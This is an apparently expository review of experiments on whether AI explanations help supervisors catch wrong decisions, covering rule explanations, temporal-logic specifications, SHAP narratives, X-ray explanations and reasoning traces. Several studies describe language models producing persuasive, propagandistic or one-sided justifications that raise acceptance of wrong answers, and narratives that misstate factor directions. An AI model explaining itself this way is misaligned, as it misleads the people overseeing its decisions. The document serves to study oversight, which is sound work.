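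The supervisor also has to check whether the rule itself is right. An if-then statement contains no reason for choosing 40% over 50%, so the supervisor needs knowledge from elsewhere, such as the lender's policy. The refusal of the loan for new workers failed only this check. An experiment on rule explanations can therefore give quite different results depending on which kind of error the researchers build in.

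### Rules compared with examples

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested rules as explanations for a system whose own rules were sometimes wrong. The participants, who didn't have diabetes, imagined being a diabetic patient choosing a higher or lower insulin dose than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them based on factors such as temperature, sleep and planned exercise. One group saw rules that gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed. A second group saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had. The rest saw only the advice.

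In the first of two experiments, 45 people studied 18 cases and then saw 30 new ones without any advice. For each new case, they predicted what the system would advise and picked the factor that would decide it. The rules made people somewhat better at picking the decisive factor, but neither the rules nor the examples made them better at predicting the advice. One possible reason is that people learned which factor mattered without learning whether it called for a higher dose, as hot weather did in this system, or a lower one, as exercise did.

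The second experiment, with 45 different people, measured whether they followed wrong advice. Some of the system's thresholds were incorrect. For example, a temperature above 26°C called for a higher dose, but the system's threshold was 31°C. At 28°C, a rule explanation could therefore report the system's threshold accurately even though the advice was wrong. Participants could discover this in 18 practice cases with feedback, six of which had wrong advice. They then decided 30 more cases with the advice in view.

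People who saw rules or examples followed the system's advice more often than people who saw no explanation, even when the advice was wrong, but they did not make more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected examples to be persuasive, but thought rules were too factual to persuade people much. They suggest that neither kind of explanation improved decisions because both gave details about a single case without the underlying reason. For example, a participant who read "31°C" learned what the system did, but not why heat affects insulin.

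Because only two doses were possible, these results give some information about the hit rate (H) and the false acceptance rate (F). If people follow the advice more often but are right no more often, they must accept one extra unsound decision for every extra sound one. If a third of the advice was wrong, as in the practice cases, F must have risen by about twice as much as H. However, the evidence that accuracy was unchanged is weak, because each experiment divided 45 people among three groups. The comparison between rules and examples also mixes form with content, because the rules stated the threshold, while people had to estimate it from the examples.

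### Rule length and misread rules

Longer rules can be more precise, but people find them harder to use. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* sets the usual target of a few short rules that cover as many cases as possible. There is some evidence that the number of factors in a rule also affects reliance. Van der Waa and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rules with too many factors led people to over-rely on the system, while rules with too few led them to rely on themselves.

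*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar tension from interviews with 32 lay people about 12 kinds of explanation. The interviews covered house prices, diabetes risk, self-driving cars and identifying birds. Participants sorted cards with mock explanations and said which they would want for different purposes. Some liked rules because they resembled the way a person explains things. But rules quickly lost that appeal as they got longer, and short ones could seem uninformative. One participant objected to the lack of precision in a rule for identifying a bird, saying it "could apply to so many other birds". Decision trees did worse. Several people found even a tree with two features and two levels confusing, and many looked only for the branch that matched their own case.

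Some participants also thought that people had given the rules to the AI as instructions. One described a self-driving car rule as written instructions "already fed into the system". Jin and colleagues mention this as a concern about technical knowledge, but it could also greatly affect whether people notice errors. A supervisor who thinks the loan rule is the lender's own instruction has no reason to ask whether it is right, and may approve refusals that the policy forbids. The interviews can't show how often this would happen, since nobody had to accept or reject real decisions. Labeling the rule "pattern found in the AI's past decisions" might prevent the misunderstanding.

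### Reading a formal specification

A rule explanation covers one decision. A formal specification is a set of logical constraints on everything an agent may do, and engineers often write one for a robot before it acts. Many use temporal logic, which adds expressions about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In signal temporal logic (STL), the two main operators are G, for "globally", and F, for "finally". Each comes with a time window:

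G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b.

F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment from a to b.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on a grid within 30 steps without coming within one square of a guard. An engineer could write:

F[0,30] (at goal) ∧ G[0,30] (distance to guard > 1)

A formula might require a robot to reach the goal at some point in the first 30 steps and to stay more than one square from the guard throughout those steps. If the engineer mistakenly limits the second condition to the first 20 steps, the formula still sounds reasonable, but it allows the robot to walk into the guard at step 25. To find this fault, a reader has to think of a behaviour that the formula permits and the engineer didn't intend. That is harder than checking a loan rule against a payslip, because the reader must consider every possible behaviour instead of a single case.

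People also misread the operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL that describes a sequence of steps without time windows. They began after seeing a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL, even though the audience knew something about the subject and didn't notice the mistake. Over two years, they gave students on a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL exercises about a panel of coloured lights and, later, a robotic locomotive.

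| Task | Errors by students | Errors by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a formula in English | 23–24% | 15% |
| Writing a formula from an English description | 47% | 28% |

People often misunderstood the operator U, for "until". The formula Red U Green requires the green light to come on eventually. In one round of 57 students, half overlooked this when translating formulas into English. Others thought the red light had to go off when the green one came on, which the formula doesn't require. The English sentence "Red is on until Green is on" leaves both points open, so translating a formula into words doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. Many people also left out "always" when writing formulas, so a constraint they meant for every step applied only to the first.

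### Can people tell whether a specification is safe?

Engineers often describe specifications as "interpretable", meaning that people can understand them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested it on anyone other than the people who wrote the paper.

Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 62 people, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. They also studied the notation and did practice questions with feedback. They then judged 30 specifications for the blue team, each paired with a starting position. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would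 win the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose.

Each specification appeared as a raw formula, an English version with one statement per line, or a decision tree. All three presented the same formulas, so the experiment is one of the cleaner tests of form with content held constant. Format had no detectable effect. Participants mostly preferred the English text, but it didn't make their judgements more accurate. With 62 people making 30 judgements each, a large advantage for one format would probably have been visible. The result applies only to these three formats, and a narrative explaining the purpose of each constraint would have changed the content as well as the form.

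Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average participant.

People were also right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. They would then correctly accept valid specifications but miss the fault in many invalid ones. For a supervisor, wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous mistake, because it means approving a system that can fail.

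Scores rose slightly with self-reported familiarity with formal logic (a correlation of 0.28), but varied widely among the 13 most familiar people. These 13 were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use. Asking experts how sure they felt would therefore have given an organisation almost no help in deciding which specifications to recheck. Siu and colleagues note, however, that the experts' normal work rarely involves checking specifications by hand.

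### Constructing examples of what a robot might do

If people approve specifications because they consider too few behaviours, having them construct some themselves might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *STL* with 55 people and a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to stationary opponents. Each person judged ten specifications, this time only as valid or invalid.

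A control group only had to answer, while the other participants had to support their answers by moving the robot around the grid. They had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it to answer "invalid". Some of them also got feedback from a program that checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
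|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, each group had about 15 members or fewer. With groups that small, a gain of five points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. Drawing routes clearly took longer, and it could have had a useful benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. Confidence again did not reliably indicate who was right, but the experiment did not detect the bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues found.

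The routes people drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Yet when a specification was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were *more* likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found three real ways to win and concluded that the robot would always win. More winning routes could not have proved that, because a single losing route would disprove it. People who correctly answered "invalid" more often relied on a route that the specification ruled out, so they were right for the wrong reason.

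One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such cases might help, and that lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants might be better at the task than logicians. Nobody in the experiment received that training, so this is a guess.

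### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

It is tempting to read the rise from 45% to 65% as progress, but the two tests differed in ways that affect the score.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |

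A common way to adjust for guessing is to calculate how far a score lies between chance and perfection:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives about 18% for the first experiment and 30% for the second, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. But the adjustment assumes people who didn't know the answer chose evenly among the options, and the affirmation bias suggests they didn't.

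Because the first experiment had a third answer, people who rejected a losing specification after wrongly concluding that no plan could satisfy it got no credit, even though a supervisor who did the same would have stopped a faulty system. If Siu and colleagues had counted only whether people approved or rejected, the score could have been higher than 45% but not lower. For the same reason, their accuracy figures can't be converted directly into H and F. The games and the training also differed between the experiments, and Hurley and colleagues removed the people who had given up. Their specifications were longer, which should have made the task harder, although neither experiment detected an effect of complexity.

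### The case for formal rules

Engineers still have reason to write formal specifications. Temporal logic can replace an ambiguous instruction, such as "keep away from the guard", with a precise one, such as "more than one square away at every moment from 0 to 30". That precision also lets a computer do much of the checking. Given a mathematical model of a robot, verification software can sometimes prove that every behaviour of the robot satisfies the formula. A simpler program, called a monitor, can test one recorded route, as in the feedback that Hurley and colleagues gave.

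Engineers distinguish this work, verification, from validation, which means judging whether the specification captures what people want. In the loan example, software can check the conditions and the logic, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is right. The experiments used winning a game as a stand-in for that judgement so that there would be a correct answer, but a real user's wishes are harder to write down. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argues that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from programs that fail to meet them. If she is right, automatic verification leaves people with validation, which is the most important part of the job and one they do badly.

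A defender of formal rules could object that the experiments made people work through the logic in their heads, and that people might do better if software handled the logic and showed them its consequences. *ASQ-IT* is one such system, for agents that learn by trial and error. Users choose conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1" and "ends in lane 4", and the system turns them into a temporal logic formula and finds matching video clips of a simulated car.

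Amitai and colleagues tested whether lay people could use it. Success rates were around 90% on four of six multiple-choice questions about what a query meant or which query matched a description or clip. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring constraints on the middle of a clip. In a second test, 13 graduate students tried to find the event that made a car start driving dangerously. Four of the eight who could search for clips identified it exactly, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection. The numbers are far too small to establish a benefit, but the students with the search tool looked for clips that could prove them wrong, which Siu and colleagues' participants apparently often failed to do. Six of the eight revised their first idea.

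### Choosing between formulas by judging scenarios

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, go further and let people check a formula without reading it. In their tool, called pick, a user describes what they want in ordinary language and a language model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four. The tool then looks for concrete scenarios on which the candidates disagree. If L(A) is the set of scenarios that formula A accepts, and L(B) is the set that B accepts, the useful scenarios are those in

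(L(A) \ L(B)) ∪ (L(B) \ L(A))

which means the ones that exactly one of the two formulas accepts. The user marks each scenario as acceptable, unacceptable or unsure, and every answer counts for or against all the candidates at once. By default, a candidate drops out after two answers against it, so that one slip doesn't eliminate the right formula. The process ends with one formula, or with none if the user's answers fit no candidate.

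One test description is that a red light is on in exactly one step. A plausible but wrong formula is F(r ∧ X(G ¬r)), where r means "red is on" and X means "in the next step". It reads "at some point red is on, and from the next step it is always off". Few readers would notice that this also allows red to be on several times before it goes off for good. But when the tool shows an example with red on for two steps and then off forever, anyone who wants exactly one red step can see that the example is wrong.

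Prasad and colleagues tested the method on patterns for matching text and on policies that control who may view or edit files. In each study, 50 people chose directly from a list of candidates, 50 rated scenarios with the list visible, and 50 rated scenarios without seeing the list.

| Task | Chose from list | Rated scenarios, list visible | Rated scenarios, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
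| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Rating scenarios gave higher accuracy on every task, though the improvements for variable names and the technology policy were not statistically significant. The gain was especially large for calendar dates, where every candidate was wrong and should have been rejected. Even experienced people made mistakes when choosing from the list. None of the 13 who regularly used text patterns got both the first task and the calendar dates right. Showing people the formulas while they rated scenarios made no detectable difference.

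A perfect reasoner could have derived the scenarios from the list of candidates, but seeing them saved participants the work of finding the cases that mattered. That may be why pick helped when drawing routes had not, since Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of the revealing case themselves. However, the two experiments used different tasks and participants, and nobody has compared the methods directly.

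The evidence for temporal logic is more indirect. People who were not assumed to have any training reached the correct formula 56% of the time using pick, which offers candidate formulas. In two earlier studies, people trained in linear temporal logic (LTL) wrote formulas for the same descriptions and got 43% and 44% right. Their task was harder because they had to write a formula from scratch, while the correct one was always among pick's candidates. Most of the advantage for pick users came from the description with exactly one red step, and the differences on the other two descriptions were not significant.

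People who rate scenarios with pick may also make safer errors. In the study of access policies, they were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate policy as people who chose from the list. Rejecting them all is an error if one of the policies was correct, but the user knows that they have no answer. People who chose from the list more often ended up with a policy that looked right but gave access to the wrong people. Prasad and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards and present it only as something to investigate.

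A supervisor could check the loan rule in the same way. They may have no opinion on whether the 40% threshold is appropriate, but if they are shown an applicant for the new workers' loan who has been employed for ten months and spends 41% of income on debt, they may see at once that the rule requires refusal although the policy favours acceptance. This works only if the supervisor knows the right answer for each applicant. Prasad and colleagues point out that some requests have no agreed answer, such as a list of the countries in North America. In those cases, pick can show users the options, but they still have to decide which one they want.

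## Narratives built from a model's factors

When a model contains no rules, developers often explain its decisions with a table of factor weights rather than fitted rules. The table shows how much each fact about a case changed the result. Most supervisors would struggle to read these tables, so researchers have started using language models to turn them into narratives.

### From factor weights to prose

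The weights usually come from SHAP, the method behind the earlier credit example. SHAP calculates how much the model's average output changes when one more factor becomes known, then averages this change over every order in which the factors could become known. The weight of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of factors, the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and f(S) is the average output given only the facts in S. The weights add up to the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output.

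Suppose a model refuses applicants only if their debt payments exceed 40% of income and they have been in work for under a year. Half of all applicants have debt payments that high, a fifth have been in work for under a year, and the two conditions are unrelated.

| Known facts about the applicant | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| High debt | 20% |
| Short time in work | 50% |
| Both | 100% |

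High debt raises the chance of refusal by 10 percentage points if it is added first and by 50 if it is added second, so its weight is the average, 30. A short time in work raises the chance by 40 points if it is added first and by 80 if it is added second, so its weight is 60.

These weights are correct, but they don't show that the model refuses only when both conditions are met. A fair summary of them would be that the applicant was refused mainly for their short time in work, with high debt adding to the concern. A supervisor who read this might expect the model to refuse most people in new jobs, even those with little debt, all of whom it would accept. Better wording can't fix the summary, because the table it is based on lacks the necessary information.

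The next step is to give the table to a language model. Cedro and Martens give the model the prediction, the facts of the case, the SHAP weights and a description of the data and task, and ask for five sentences. To get a narrative instead of a description, they add their four rules. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) use a similar prompt, with the weights sorted by size and the answer limited to six bullet points and 200 words.

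One of the four rules is to give the causes and effects behind the prediction, but a table of weights contains no reasons. If the narrative explains why a factor matters, the language model supplied the reason from its general knowledge. For example, one of the credit narratives suggests that the prediction may reflect a trend in which "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers", but nothing in the weights supports this.

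### Measuring narrativity

Cedro and Martens also propose ways to measure how closely a text follows their rules. To test for continuity, they shuffle the sentences and see how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict. Perplexity, a standard measure of this difficulty, is higher for less predictable text.

continuity = (shuffled perplexity − original perplexity) / original perplexity

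Shuffling the sentences raised the perplexity of the credit narrative from 15.10 to 22.89, a score of 0.52. For the version that listed the weights in sentences, perplexity rose from 4.65 to 6.49, a score of 0.40. Sentence order therefore mattered more in the narrative, although this is one shuffle of one example. The narrative was also less repetitive, with about 92% of its two-word sequences distinct, compared with 62% in the list.

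Meaningless text can easily score well on simple counts like these. Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless paragraph, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands", that matched or beat the real narrative on most of them. So they combine the counts with a measure of how quickly a text becomes predictable as sentences are added. Across six datasets, the combined measures separated narratives from template-based lists more reliably. Cedro and Martens didn't test whether higher-scoring narratives help people.

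None of these measures compares the text with the weights, and the texts in Cedro and Martens show why that matters. Several systems explained the same prediction, that a 22-year-old renter was a good credit risk. Two of them, Explingo and XAIstories, use a language model to put SHAP weights into words. The table shows whether each text implies that a factor counted for or against the prediction, though the XAIstories texts are vague enough to allow some interpretation.

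| Source | Loan amount | Age | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP weights | Bad risk | Good risk | Good risk |
| Explingo without sample texts | Bad risk | Bad risk | Bad risk |
| Explingo with the four rules | Bad risk | Good risk | Bad risk |
| XAIstories | Good risk | Bad risk | Bad risk |
| XAIstories with the four rules | Bad risk | Bad risk | Bad risk |

None of the four texts gets all three directions right. Both Explingo texts end by describing a push towards bad risk, although the model predicted good risk. One likely cause of the errors is that a plus or minus sign doesn't show which outcome a factor favours, so the language model has to guess. The two XAIstories versions had the best average ranks on the narrativity measures.

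Software can catch this kind of mistake. Cedro and Martens cite work by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues that checks whether a narrative correctly states the order and signs of the weights and the facts of the case, such as the applicant's age. Explingo uses a second language model to grade each narrative. But a supervisor who sees only the narrative can't check it against the weights.

### Why stories might help or mislead

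There is good evidence that people understand and remember stories better than essays. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 37 articles, with 78 samples and 33,078 participants. Individual experiments had conflicting results, but stories had the advantage overall. Whether researchers had tried to match the content of the two texts made no detectable difference to this advantage.

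Mar and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Stories follow the order of time and cause, as everyday experience does. Essays often lack the linking words, such as "because", that show how ideas fit together. Stories also tend to be about familiar things, so readers can fill in what the text leaves out. For example, few readers need to be told why a character feels hurt when friends leave them out of a party.

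Only some of this applies to a narrative about a credit score, which can use linking words but has no characters pursuing goals. Remembering the explanation better is of little use while it is still on the screen, though it could help a supervisor learn, over many cases, how a system tends to decide.

Filling in gaps can also mislead readers. In this model, being 22 and renting both counted in the applicant's favour, but many people would assume the opposite because it fits a familiar story about credit. A narrative that gets the direction of these effects wrong may therefore seem more natural than a correct one, and a reader who takes coherence as a sign of truth will miss the error.

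### The same facts as a story and as direct text

Researchers need to keep the facts the same when they compare a story with plainer prose, so Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) generated both from a shared list of facts. Their software starts from a diagram of causes and effects, calculates what happens when one factor changes, and records every relationship, number and limit of the model. A language model then uses this record to write a direct text, which describes the variables and how they affect each other, and a story, which adds a fictional character, a goal and a sequence of events. Automatic checks look for missing facts and unsupported claims, and researchers review the result. Paired texts differed in length by less than 10%.

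The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the story form, because the direct texts also use more technical terms, such as "common cause", which could make it easier to find the answer to a question. Deng and colleagues accept that they are comparing the two kinds of text as wholes.

In one experiment, 240 adults were randomly assigned to read either stories or direct texts about private tutoring and interest rates. Everyone saw the same diagrams and answered the same six multiple-choice questions. One question was why students with more tutoring scored lower overall, but higher than students who had started at the same level. The story group got 91.5% of answers right and the direct group 87.9%. Two statistical models of this difference gave different results.

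| Model | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects model | 1.55 | 0.34 to 7.10 |
| Generalised estimating equations (GEE) | 1.89 | 1.02 to 3.48 |

The mixed-effects model estimates how much a story changes a given person's odds of a right answer, while GEE estimates the change in odds for the group as a whole. Suppose half of a group normally gets 50% of answers right, the other half gets 90%, and a story doubles everyone's odds. The two halves then score about 67% and 95%, and the group average rises from 70% to 81%. The group's odds ratio is only about 1.8, even though each person's is 2. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference* also says that GEE estimates are normally closer to no effect than mixed-effects estimates.

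Here the GEE estimate is further from no effect, so the difference between the two questions can't explain the disagreement. The six test questions were probably too easy. About 77% of participants got all six right, so their scores don't show how high their ability was. The mixed-effects model has to estimate how much ability varies between people, and with so many perfect scores it can fit the data with very different effects of the story. That would explain its very wide interval. The GEE interval lies inside it, so the results don't contradict each other.

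Deng and colleagues' main test, a mixed-effects model, showed no reliable advantage for stories. Average scores were 5.49 out of 6 with stories and 5.28 with direct text, and in a simple comparison this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.21). The GEE result is therefore weak evidence of a small benefit.

The benefit seemed largest for questions about which factors to hold constant when measuring a total effect. For instance, tutoring changes how much students study alone, so holding self-study constant would hide part of tutoring's effect. A story that follows events from tutoring to self-study to test scores might make this easier to see. The estimated gain was 9 percentage points in the GEE analysis, but the mixed-effects analysis didn't confirm it, and there were only two such questions.

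Even a clear benefit wouldn't show that stories help supervisors. Participants had no AI decisions to accept or reject, and the texts were accurate, so the experiment measured causal reasoning and provides no hit rate (H) or false acceptance rate (F). Stories might make false accounts easier to follow as well as true ones.

In a second study, Deng and colleagues let 24 people switch freely between diagrams, direct texts and stories. Twenty used the direct text to check details such as the direction of an effect. Nearly all used the story or saw its value for understanding an unfamiliar subject, but seven found its details distracting. One participant formed a first idea from the story and checked it against the direct text, a check that a supervisor with only a narrative couldn't make.

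### Tests of narratives built from factor weights

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes how the XAIstories developers compared their narratives with raw SHAP output. General users found the narratives more convincing in 93% of cases. The narratives also improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but didn't change how often they agreed with the model. These results don't show whether people noticed wrong predictions.

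Lukassen and colleagues used language models instead of people to test whether factor narratives help readers with five tasks. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use from earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the narratives and judged the forecasts. In one task, they estimated each forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the data, the SHAP weights and the forecasting model's accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when they also saw a narrative.

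The narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. A control with uninformative text suggested that having any text at all raised the judges' confidence. When the data was unlike anything in the forecasting model's training, the narratives appeared to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

These results may not apply to people. A language model that can already use a table of weights gains little from a summary of it, as the theorem by Guo and colleagues would suggest. A loan officer who can't read the table could gain much more from the summary, but it could also falsely reassure them just as much.

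### Neutral, persuasive and propagandistic explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested narratives on people, but they weren't built from factor weights. GPT-4o made each prediction and then wrote its own explanation, which may not match how it reached the prediction. The 320 participants were in eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether adults earned more than $108,000 a year, and four judged whether students would pass a class. For each task, one group saw only the prediction and three saw explanations in different styles.

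The researchers changed only the last instruction in the prompt, which asked for a plain explanation, "a persuasive style" or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In one case, a 28-year-old executive worked 28 hours a week. The plain version said that this was less than full time and that bonuses might make up for it. The propaganda version called the short hours "a strategic choice" and compared her degree to "a sword of triumph".

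Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 67–69% for students and 72–76% for incomes. The neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance over predictions alone (p = 0.03), and participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between styles (p = 0.44). The researchers had expected more persuasive texts to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. People may have discounted the propaganda because it was so obvious, and a calm, reasonable tone could be harder to guard against.

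In a follow-up analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Most predictions were right, so following the AI more often should have raised accuracy. As in van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, increased reliance with no gain in accuracy implies that F rose by more than H. This experiment may have missed a small gain in accuracy, but the pattern is still a bad sign for error detection.

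People also took longer to decide after reading propaganda, and their times varied widely. Timing started only after the whole text had appeared, word by word, so the delay doesn't include the time it took to display. Explanations had no detectable effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was about 30% with predictions alone, 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive texts and 24% with propaganda, but these differences weren't significant.

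### Text and image highlights for chest X-rays

The clearest evidence that text can hide errors comes from medicine. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

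Participants saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heat map of the areas that most influenced the AI, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The text described the evidence for the finding, such as its location and severity. A system trained on real radiology reports wrote the text after receiving the AI's suggestion, so it tended to describe evidence for that suggestion even when the suggestion was wrong.

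Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This greater agreement also helped them accept some correct suggestions that came with poor explanations. The pattern looks more like people being readier to accept suggestions than being better at judging them.

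Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues used these ratings to divide the cases into four types.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| More accurate explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

A misleading explanation can describe an image correctly, so a supervisor who checks only the description could still accept a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the explanations got high ratings. In misleading cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI if they saw a text explanation than if they saw none.

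Heat maps and text worked best together in revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation was a good guide to the quality of the suggestion. In those cases, people who saw both were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only heat maps. This may be because a heat map over the wrong part of the chest is easy to notice and makes people question the text. The combination also contains more information, so its advantage isn't due only to form.

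Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide for choosing an explanation. On average, they ranked text first and heat maps last, and they thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference among 166 people who compared explanations of whether product reviews were fake. These participants rated texts written by a language model above highlighted words on all six scales, including trust and persuasiveness. However, the prompt asked the model for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and the researchers didn't measure whether the texts helped anyone spot a wrong classification.

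Adding a heat map to the text barely slowed the doctors and students. They averaged 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

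## Explanations and reasoning written by language models

The text that accompanies a language model's own decision can take several forms. A reasoning trace is the text the model writes before its answer. It is often long because it includes attempts that the model checks and abandons. A reasoning summary is a shorter version of the trace, usually written by a second model. A one-sided justification is written after the answer, by a model that is given the question and the answer and instructed to explain why the answer is right, even if it is wrong. A two-sided explanation is also written after the answer, but gives reasons for and against it.

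*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared all four. One of its problems shows how much the texts can differ. The model DeepSeek R1 had to evaluate an integral and correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. Its trace contains a shortcut for symmetrical integrals, a doubt about whether the shortcut always holds, a proof that it does, the full calculation and a note on how to format the letter A. The summary, by GPT-4o-mini, keeps the shortcut but replaces most of the calculation with the words "After performing the necessary calculations", so a reader cannot check those steps.

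Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided justification from the question and answer alone, so it is a tidy proof that isn't based on R1's working. V3 also wrote the two-sided explanation, whose case against the answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them.

The texts therefore differ in content and length as well as form. The limit was 500 words for two-sided explanations and 250 for summaries and one-sided justifications.

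### Judging answers to hard science problems

Palod and colleagues took their problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the AI's answers, and each of the other four also saw one kind of text. Everyone judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

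The hit rate (H) and false acceptance rate (F) below are from the experiment, and d′ and c follow from them.

| Participants saw | H | F | d′ | c | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
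| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read traces told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read two-sided explanations, as measured by d′. They also did better than the answer-only group, accepting about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved this ability, and that traces and one-sided justifications just made people accept more answers of both kinds.

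The paper's figures show that the two-sided group and the summary group each accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the paper describes the two-sided group as the only one that did both.

Of the two groups with the highest d′, trace readers accepted answers more readily than the two-sided group, with a c of −0.39 against −0.19. If their d′ had stayed the same but they had been as strict as the two-sided group, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost the same as the two-sided group. Perhaps the case against the answer worked mainly as a warning to be careful, and a plain warning next to a trace would have the same effect. The experiment didn't test that combination.

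### How much the comparison can bear

Each rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so all of these differences are uncertain. The standard error of each d′ is about 0.18, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.5. Trace readers scored 0.42 higher than the answer-only group and the two-sided group scored 0.38 higher, but both differences are within this margin, so neither advantage is secure. The gap of 0.04 between traces and two-sided explanations is almost no evidence that either format is better.

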